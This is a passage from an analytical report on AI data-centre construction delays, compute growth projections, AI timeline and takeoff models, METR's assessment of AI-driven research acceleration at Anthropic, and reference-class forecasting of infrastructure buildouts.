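The later figures come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Meta Prometheus*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and from its overview of all its sites. The delay for Prometheus is based on Epoch AI's current projection that Meta will reach 804 MW of IT power in April 2027.

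At least four of the five sites were late, although all were under construction and the forecasts were made no more than eight months ahead. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a four-month delay leaves it at 74% of the forecast, and an eleven-month delay leaves it at 43%. But the five sites together had about 4.4 GW of IT power by the end of November, or 5.7 GW of total power, because Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had grown well past one gigawatt. Colossus 2 also reached the 1.4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had forecast for 2026.

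Some of these delays may be measurement errors. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, and its power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville a borderline case, so that site may be smaller than it estimated. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of Abilene's eight buildings were running. Days later, the chips' owner, Oracle, posted that 200 MW was operational, which meant only two were running.

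Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced in January 2025. Crusoe finished the site's first two buildings in a year, the fastest construction that Cleanview had measured. The next two were due in March 2026, according to permits, but Epoch AI estimates that they opened in May, while Cleanview reports that they were still not online in June. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW. Microsoft took over the 900 MW expansion, so the cancellation reduced OpenAI's planned compute at Abilene but not necessarily the total planned worldwide.

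Stargate's seven American sites are planned to reach a combined capacity of more than 9 GW by 2029, but only Abilene was running in April 2026. Stan's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports that New Mexico twice refused the route of a gas pipeline for a 2.2 GW site in the state, and that the pipeline has slipped to February 2027. A month later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected that the site would be completed in late 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle reportedly delays several new OpenAI data centers because of shortages* reports that Oracle moved other sites from 2027 to 2028 for lack of workers and materials. OpenAI and its partners have also halted planned sites in Britain and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

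Broader surveys also find many delays, though they often count late projects together with cancelled ones. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 140 data centres, with 16 GW of capacity, due to open that year. It expected 30% to 50% of them to be late or never built (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). But up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), and building typically takes 12 to 18 months. Up to about two thirds of the capacity would therefore miss its date, a larger share than Sightline expected.

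In October 2026, iNews24, a Korean news site, relayed a Financial Times report that at least 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year. We can't calculate a failure rate from this without knowing how many projects went ahead. MEED quotes a figure from the data firm GlobalData that 90% of 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction. Many of these may be on schedule, since American projects take about 11 months on average to break ground.

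Delays at giant sites affect only part of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked held about 27% of deployed AI compute worldwide in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were also seeking sites of 20 to 30 MW while they waited for the large ones, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026). However, it would take about forty of these smaller sites to replace a gigawatt.

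### Do larger projects take longer?

Using spending figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in developers' compute would soon slow. Nobody knows how much a thousandfold larger investment would earn, so investors will prefer to scale up in steps and check the returns on each step before paying for the next. Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger projects require kinds of construction that take longer.

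| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

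From these estimates, Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

Most of that five-year delay comes from assuming that developers wait for each project to open before starting the next, so that the extra months at each step accumulate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or a little over five steps of 2.2-fold, and adds only about 1.8 years to the lead time of the final project. If developers start each project before the previous one opens, the delay could be less than two years.

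So far, developers have not waited for one project to finish before starting the next. OpenAI had several Stargate sites under construction before Abilene was finished, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Spending has sped up since Epoch AI made the argument. The lead times look about right, since Abilene and New Carlisle each took between two and three years. Longer lead times may matter more once developers need new chip factories, which take longer to build, because developers cannot build forty small ones instead.

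Epoch AI gives reasons the effect might be weaker. Better benchmarks could show investors a model's value before its release, and builders can sometimes work much faster, as xAI did with Colossus 1. The argument also applies to a developer's total compute rather than its largest training run, which could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if the developer gave training a larger share of the total.

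### Announced, contracted, under construction, running

Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company was then spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. At that rate the commitments would last 22 years, but if spending kept growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, they would last about two and a half. The total is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Anthropic will have in any given year. Dividing it by the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity would not give the number of gigawatts either, because rent also covers electricity, staff and the owner's profit.

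A contract is stronger evidence than an announcement, but it may have conditions. Anthropic has a $45 billion agreement with the British company Nscale for capacity in West Virginia. According to iNews24, Anthropic could end the agreement if Nscale fails to raise the money or misses its delivery deadline. Counting all $45 billion in a projection means assuming that Nscale will raise the money and deliver on time.

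Construction is even stronger evidence, but the opening date remains uncertain. In May 2026, foundations were visible for several of the 14 additional buildings planned at New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects all 14 to open in March 2028, raising the site's IT power from 1,037 MW to 1,925 MW. It bases that date on the earlier buildings, which took 22 months to open from the same stage.

A data centre reported as "operational" may be running only part of its planned capacity. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) described New Carlisle as "fully operational" in October 2025 and gave its eventual power as 2.2 GW. Only seven of the 30 planned buildings were running then, with about 0.5 GW of total power. A reader who assumed that all 2.2 GW was already running would have overestimated Anthropic's capacity there more than fourfold.

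## How do AI timeline and takeoff models turn compute into dates?

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability, and a takeoff model estimates how fast AI will improve once it helps to do AI research. Most of these models have the same three parts. They project training compute, multiply it by the gain from better algorithms to get effective compute, and link effective compute to what AI can do, through either a threshold or a trend. With a threshold, the date follows from

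years to threshold = ln(effective compute needed ÷ effective compute today) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute × yearly gain from algorithms)

Suppose AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute to automate some kind of work. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and reaches the threshold in 3.4 years. A threshold ten times higher would take ten months longer to reach. If training compute stops growing, algorithms alone take 8.4 years, assuming they keep improving at the same rate without more chips. That assumption is the main dispute about these models.

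### Thresholds based on the human brain

Early forecasters compared computers directly with the brain. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, used the number of operations the brain performs each second to predict human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model instead estimates how much compute it would take to train a system like the brain. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives her median estimate as 10³⁵ FLOP, about five billion times what GPT-4 used. Better algorithms reduce this requirement over time. The model calculates the compute available by multiplying what a developer spends on its largest training run by performance per dollar. Her projection of that spending has been roughly right so far, and it reaches its limit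 of 1% of GDP in the early 2040s.

The model put human-level AI at about 2050, and Cotra later moved her estimate to 2040. A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist argued that the result depends almost entirely on Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. One reason is that the model limits training budgets to a fixed share of GDP. Once spending reaches that limit, it can grow only as fast as the economy, so most further growth in compute has to come from cheaper computing.

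Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model builds on Cotra's threshold and adds the effect of AI on its own development. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of human work, by economic value, to all of it. In the model, compute grows at its existing rate until a "wakeup", when investors realise how valuable AI is, and then grows much faster, like munitions production in wartime. Davidson guessed that the wakeup would happen around 2034. If the surge in hyperscaler capex since 2024 counts as the wakeup, it happened about ten years earlier than he guessed.

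Compute also determines how many AI researchers a developer can run. In one of Davidson's examples, a developer trains a human-level AI with 10³² FLOP over four months. It then uses a tenth of the same chips to run about 100 million copies, each needing 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. If doubling the efficiency of AI software takes four million researcher-years by then, a hundred times as much as when Davidson wrote, the copies can do it in a month or less. With half the chips they would take twice as long, so a compute shortfall at this stage would delay the doubling by only weeks. But the example doesn't count the chips the copies would need for experiments.

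Davidson was very unsure how much effective compute must grow to get from 20% automation to full automation. His range is one to nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with about four the most likely. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take one to nine years. The model's typical result is about three years because it assumes that AI speeds up its own development.

The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others. Changing the threshold moves the date of human-level AI, but few parameter changes prevent rapid acceleration. Two that do are assuming that extra researchers barely speed up the work and assuming a severe bottleneck. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters may adjust such parameters, perhaps without noticing, until the date matches prevailing opinion.

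Accounts differ on whether Davidson's original date was 2040 or 2043. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. Updating the inputs with newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly ten years earlier.

Epoch AI's GATE model uses a similar threshold and also lets automation speed up AI research. It calculates how much investors would choose to spend, given the returns from automation, instead of assuming a fixed spending path. An error in its compute path would therefore come from a wrong assumption about returns or investor behavior. With its median parameters, the model projects human-level AI in 2034.

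### Trends in what AI can do

Newer forecasting models use measurements of AI instead of comparisons with the brain. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon of leading models on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A forecaster can extend that trend to predict a date without mentioning compute, but this assumes that compute and staff will keep growing, and algorithms will keep improving, as they did over that period.

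The timelines model behind *AI 2027* extended the same trend, with rough adjustments for changes in compute growth and for AI's help with research. Its median dates for a "superhuman coder" were 2027 to 2028.

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced it. The new model sets a threshold in effective compute for an "automated coder", an AI able to replace a developer's whole coding staff, based on a guess at the time horizon such an AI would need. The trend bends downwards if limits on chip production, investment or energy slow the growth in compute, and upwards as AI helps with research.

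In the model's second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. This stage ends with a "superhuman AI researcher", which makes human researchers unnecessary. In the third stage, AI improves itself. The simulations range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until the developer gets more compute.

Software accounts for most of the progress in most of the simulations, so the dates should depend less on compute than Cotra's do. The new model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, several years later than the old one, mainly because its builders now expected less help from AI before it could do all the coding, a change unrelated to compute. Eli Lifland, one of the builders, then moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

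| Model | Compute path | Link to ability | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Spending on one run rises to 1% of GDP | Compute needed to train a brain-like system | About 2050, human-level AI |
| Davidson, 2023 | Existing growth until "wakeup", then faster | Similar, plus AI's help with research | 2040 or 2043, human-level AI |
| GATE | Calculated from investors' returns | Similar, plus AI's help with research | 2034, human-level AI |
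| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Chip stock grows 2.25-fold a year | Time horizon | 2027–28, superhuman coder |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Growth that can slow | Time horizon, converted to effective compute | 2032, superhuman coder |

The time horizon has become a weaker basis for a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that interval covers about two years of progress. The model had nearly exhausted METR's set of tasks, which included few very long ones.

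In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also concede that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen to the METR trend if compute grew more slowly. They start by assuming that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute, C, multiplied by the gain from algorithms, A:

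Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve as researchers run experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

yearly increase in A = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here k is a constant, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms grow at the rate k × E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which requires

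growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If A grows faster than this, the extra experiments can't make up for ideas getting harder to find, and progress slows. If A grows more slowly, progress speeds up. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes only months.

Now let ε be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

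growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting the result for algorithms gives

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute, so halving one will halve the other. These are logarithmic growth rates, so going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving.

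Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, fourfold annual growth in compute makes the time horizon double about every seven months, which matches METR's trend. Twofold annual growth makes it double about every 14 months.

They tested whether ε is constant on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same algorithms. If ε is constant, plotting the log of the time horizon against the log of training compute should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, after allowing for differences in level between models and benchmarks. The largest Llama models were trained on little data for their size, and correcting for this raised the figure to 95%.

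The line flattened somewhat at the top, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It also covers only the link between effective compute and ability, not the assumption that experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress. The history from 2019 to 2025 can't settle that assumption either, because spending, staff and compute all grew rapidly together.

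### What a slowdown at OpenAI would do

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

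| Milestone | Delay compared with the simple trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it begins. Suppose growth in the time horizon falls to half its earlier rate in 2028. A milestone expected in 2029 on the earlier trend would then arrive one year late, and one expected in 2032 would arrive four years late. AI reaches a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, so a slowdown delays the 80% milestone more.

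The flattening in the Llama and Qwen results would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let ε decline as compute grew, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

OpenAI's spending showed no sign of slowing in 2026. Its president expected compute spending to triple, which would mean about 4.5-fold growth in compute if performance per dollar improved by 49%, as Epoch AI's trend suggests. But the forecast behind these delays put the slowdown after 2028, so fast growth in 2026 does not contradict it. OpenAI's reported revenue shortfall could still make the later spending harder to finance.

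### Can research labour replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than researchers, limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without extra chips. If such a singularity is possible, a slower buildout might delay AI very little.

They also tried a version of the model in which human researchers contribute to algorithms. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. In this version, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its trend. No company could hire that fast, but AI might supply the labour.

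People who expect AI labour to replace compute point out that researchers can get more out of the same chips. Better research taste means fewer wasted experiments, and a developer with abundant AI labour could choose research that needs little compute. But researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Evidence that new algorithms mostly help very large training runs also suggests that labour can't easily replace compute.

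Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a parameter called ρ. If labour, L, and experimental compute, E, start out equally important, then

research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

At ρ = 0, taken as a limit, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When ρ is below zero, the amount of compute limits how much research can speed up, however much labour is added. Davidson's takeoff model uses −0.5, which he took from the most similar cases in economics. The table shows how much research would speed up if labour grew and experimental compute stayed fixed.

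| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.5 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times | No change |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times | No change |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 3.8 times | No change |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times | No change |

The first two columns are still close together with ten times as much labour, and separate only when labour has grown much further. Early evidence of a speed-up can therefore rule out the last column but can hardly distinguish the first two.

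### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

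Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

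Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw figures for training compute in each area of research, but the redactions cover METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

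Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Progress comes from both algorithms and training compute, so if only algorithms speed up, they must improve about two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

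A tenfold rise in labour in one year would exceed the 6.7-fold growth needed to offset a halving of compute growth. But labour would have to grow another 6.7-fold in each following year, and both figures assume ρ = 0, where ρ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. At ρ = −0.5, ten times the labour would still make research 2.3 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of two to three.

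Davidson reaches a similar view in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He thinks the result counts against the most extreme bottleneck theory, that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The result does not test the more moderate theories he finds plausible, in which compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, and he counts this as slight evidence against such limits.

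Anthropic's training compute also kept growing during the year, though no faster than before. The assessment therefore shows that progress can speed up while training compute grows at its usual rate, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen in a year when the buildout slows.

Compute for experiments may also have grown faster. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs doubled, progress would double, and labour would account for 55% of the gain in log terms. Taking 55% of METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, in line with his conclusion that AI's labour explains less than half of the acceleration.

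Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its records, so the true share could be higher. If he is right, AI researchers need a growing supply of chips to keep progress accelerating, and a shortage would slow their work even if training runs got all the compute they needed.

The AI Futures Project, which built the AI Futures Model, changed its forecasts much more than Davidson did. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even under the most aggressive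 version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

When the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027. The dates were later when the simulations also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026. Extending recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027. These estimates all rely on METR's assessment, so they do not confirm one another. The group was still trying to work out why its model had been wrong.

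A compute forecast for 2030 would matter little to the timing of a milestone in 2027, because developers would reach it mostly with chips they have already installed or ordered. The forecast would matter again if, after that milestone, AI ran into the kind of limit Davidson considers plausible, because further acceleration would have to wait for more chips.

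## How much should the track record change a compute projection?

A forecaster who knows how earlier forecasts went wrong still has to decide which of those errors to expect again. The best-known method for this is reference-class forecasting, which estimates the likely error of a new forecast from the errors in forecasts of similar cases.

### From book sales to tram lines

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, found that people making forecasts rely on what they know about the case itself, even when that is little, and neglect what they know about how similar cases turned out. When scheduling a project, a builder may assume that no delivery will be late, nobody will strike and the weather will be normal. Each assumption is reasonable, but the chance that all of them hold may be small.

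*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken, and he recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

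Kahneman and Tversky propose five steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar cases, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, and makes an estimate from the details of the new case. The forecaster then judges how predictable such outcomes are, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies.

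The range around the estimate also needs correcting. In the studies they review, the true value typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time, instead of 2%. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class. With ρ at 0.6, even a forecaster with good information about a case should give a range 80% as wide as the one for the class.

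Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, applied the idea to transport. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average and carried 51.4% fewer passengers, and the forecasts had not improved over decades. His version has three steps because it usually takes the correction directly from the reference class. For British rail projects, planners should add 40% to the budget to have a 50% chance of staying within the new total, and 57% to have an 80% chance. The promoters of an Edinburgh tram line had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25%. Reviewers added 57% instead and arrived at £400 million.

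Planners may adjust the correction if their project is less risky than the reference class, but *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that doing so without objective evidence may bring the optimism back. Choosing the class also takes judgement, and *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes finding good data on past projects as the hardest part. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note that questions remain about the method's validity and limits. Flyvbjerg accepts that suitable classes are harder to find for new technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 as an example of a problem with almost no reference class.

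### Which past error applies?

The table collects ratios of actual to forecast values from the buildouts described earlier.

| Kind of error | Forecast | r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | British railways, 1830s | 2.0 |
| Cost | British railways, 1840s | about 1.5 |
| Completion | British railway mileage approved 1844–48 | 0.54 |
| Completion | US nuclear capacity ordered by 1984 | 0.55 at most |
| Completion | US data centre projects, 2003–25 | 0.67 |
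| Timing | Five gigawatt-scale AI sites, 2026 | up to 11 months late |
| Demand | US electricity, 1977–87 | 0.77 |
| Demand | US electricity, 1990–2000 | about 1.1 |
| Demand | Internet traffic, 1997–2001 | 0.0006 |
| Demand | US data centre electricity, 2010 | 0.62 |
| Revenue | British railways, 1830s | 0.80 |
| Revenue | British railways, 1840s | 0.6–0.7 |
| Revenue | Cloud computing, 2020 | 1.2–2.0 |
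| Spending | Hyperscaler capex, 2023 | 0.92 |
| Spending | Hyperscaler capex, 2024–26 | 1.3–1.5 |

Averaging these ratios would be a mistake because the result depends heavily on the kind of average used. For example, the ratios are 0.54 for approved railway mileage, 0.77 for electricity demand in the 1980s, 0.0006 for Internet traffic, 1.96 for Forrester's 2011 cloud forecast and 1.47 for hyperscaler capex for 2026. Their ordinary average is 0.95, which would suggest that forecasts are nearly right. Their median is 0.77, and their geometric mean is 0.24, almost entirely because of Internet traffic. The same ratio can also have opposite effects on capacity. When r is 1.5 for cost, a fixed budget buys less than planned, but when r is 1.5 for spending, companies probably build more.

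The right correction depends on how the forecaster made the projection. Someone who added up announced data centres should worry about completion, where r has been about 0.6. Someone who started from analysts' capex estimates should use the recent r of about 1.4. Kahneman and Tversky's formula works for either if the forecaster treats ln r as the quantity to predict. A forecaster who believes the projection expects r to be 1, so their own estimate of ln r is zero and the formula becomes

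corrected r = (class r)^(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, which is merely the value in the book example, a projection from announced plans should be lowered by about 18% (0.6^0.4 = 0.82), and one from analysts' estimates should be raised by about 14% (1.4^0.4 = 1.14). Both changes are small when compute is doubling or tripling every year. A forecaster who has already allowed for cancellations should not apply the 18% reduction as well.

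### Is AI like the earlier buildouts?

Goldman Sachs analysts raised their 2027 capex forecast to $1.1 trillion by assuming that additional AI investment would reach 2% to 3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms, 龙 reports. This is also reference-class forecasting, but for how much people spend in a boom rather than whether the spending earns a return. The forecast may even be cautious, since British railway investment peaked at about 7% of output, though construction almost stopped a few years later.

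The fibre builders depended on borrowed money. American telecoms companies issued more than $500 billion of bonds between 1996 and 2001 (Quartz, 2026). Hyperscalers began the AI boom with very profitable businesses, and S&P Global finds that the financing of their buildout is not yet as fragile as in the dot-com years, although capex relative to depreciation is higher than at any earlier peak. The difference in financing has been shrinking. Early in 2026, analysts expected capex to take about 92% of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, a larger share than in the dot-com boom (Finviz's *AI Overdrive*), and by the third quarter three of the companies were spending more cash than they brought in. Smaller data centre companies and private lenders add more debt (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure*, 2025).

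Suppliers are also financing their customers, as they did in the 1990s. The investor Tunguz compares the chip designer Nvidia, with $110 billion of such financing, to the equipment maker Lucent, which had $15 billion in today's money. Nvidia's financing equals 67% of its revenue, while Lucent's equaled 25%. But Nvidia generated $15.4 billion of operating cash in one quarter, while Lucent generated about $0.3 billion in a year, so Nvidia could survive losses that Lucent could not.

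Walsh (2026) points out in *The AI boom’s infrastructure problem* that unused cable can be kept until demand catches up, while idle servers lose value and cost money to run. If computing per dollar grows 49% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same money buys almost five times as much computing after four years. A chip left idle for that long would lose about 80% of its value if prices fell in step. Alderson replies in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* that chips are improving more slowly than before, so today's chips will stay useful for longer. The 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 supports his view for now, but it reflects a shortage and could reverse.

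The short life of AI chips hardly affects a compute projection while the stock is growing fast. If the stock triples every year, two thirds of the chips are less than a year old and few are ready to retire. Chip life matters a great deal if buying stops, because the stock would begin to shrink within several years. Britain, by contrast, kept its railways after the investors lost their money.

In 2026 AI companies were short of chips, memory, power and finished buildings. Alderson reports that the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and expects much more factory capacity from 2028. Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive as saying he had chips he could not plug in because he had no powered building for them, and Intel's chief executive as saying there would be "no relief until 2028". Shortages limit how far compute can exceed a projection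 in the next year or two, but they also mean demand could fall well short of expectations without leaving any chips idle.

**Efficiency.** The fibre glut grew so large because each strand's capacity rose a hundredfold in four years while demand rose fourfold. Alderson mainly argues that AI lacks this combination, because chips are improving more slowly while demand is speeding up. But he describes telecoms demand as growing linearly, when Internet traffic was doubling every year, and he looks mostly at hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The work done per unit of compute therefore rose about 1.8-fold, which would compound to about tenfold if it continued for four years. Fibre equipment improved much faster, but these gains create the same kind of risk. Alderson names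 faster efficiency gains as the biggest threat to his case.

### Are the chips busy?

In *Dark Fiber, Again*, the blogger divergentcompute argues that AI compute is following the same path as fibre. In the 1990s, he or she writes, the warning sign came before the crash, when owners of capacity started looking for customers, and talk of "excess AI compute" in 2026 is the same sign. But when one company has spare chips, another may want them, as when Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1.

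Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares supply and demand across the whole industry, measuring both in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and produces. It estimates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model that anyone can download. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

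The calculation has two parts. A model first processes the whole request at once, at a rate limited by the chips' arithmetic speed. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a rate limited by memory speed, because it must fetch its parameters from memory for each token. Epoch AI combined the two parts and adjusted the result to match 111 real test runs. It estimated that the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000. The figure falls to 6 billion for requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of AI agents that write code, and to 0.5 billion for requests of 128,000 tokens.

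This was enough for everything people were using, which one estimate puts at about 5 billion tokens a second worldwide, including the tokens that models read. But use has been growing roughly tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that software engineers who use AI daily would alone need between 0.2 and 4 billion written tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. If capacity started at 6 billion and demand started in that range and grew 2.9-fold a year relative to capacity, the surplus would last between five months and a little over three years.

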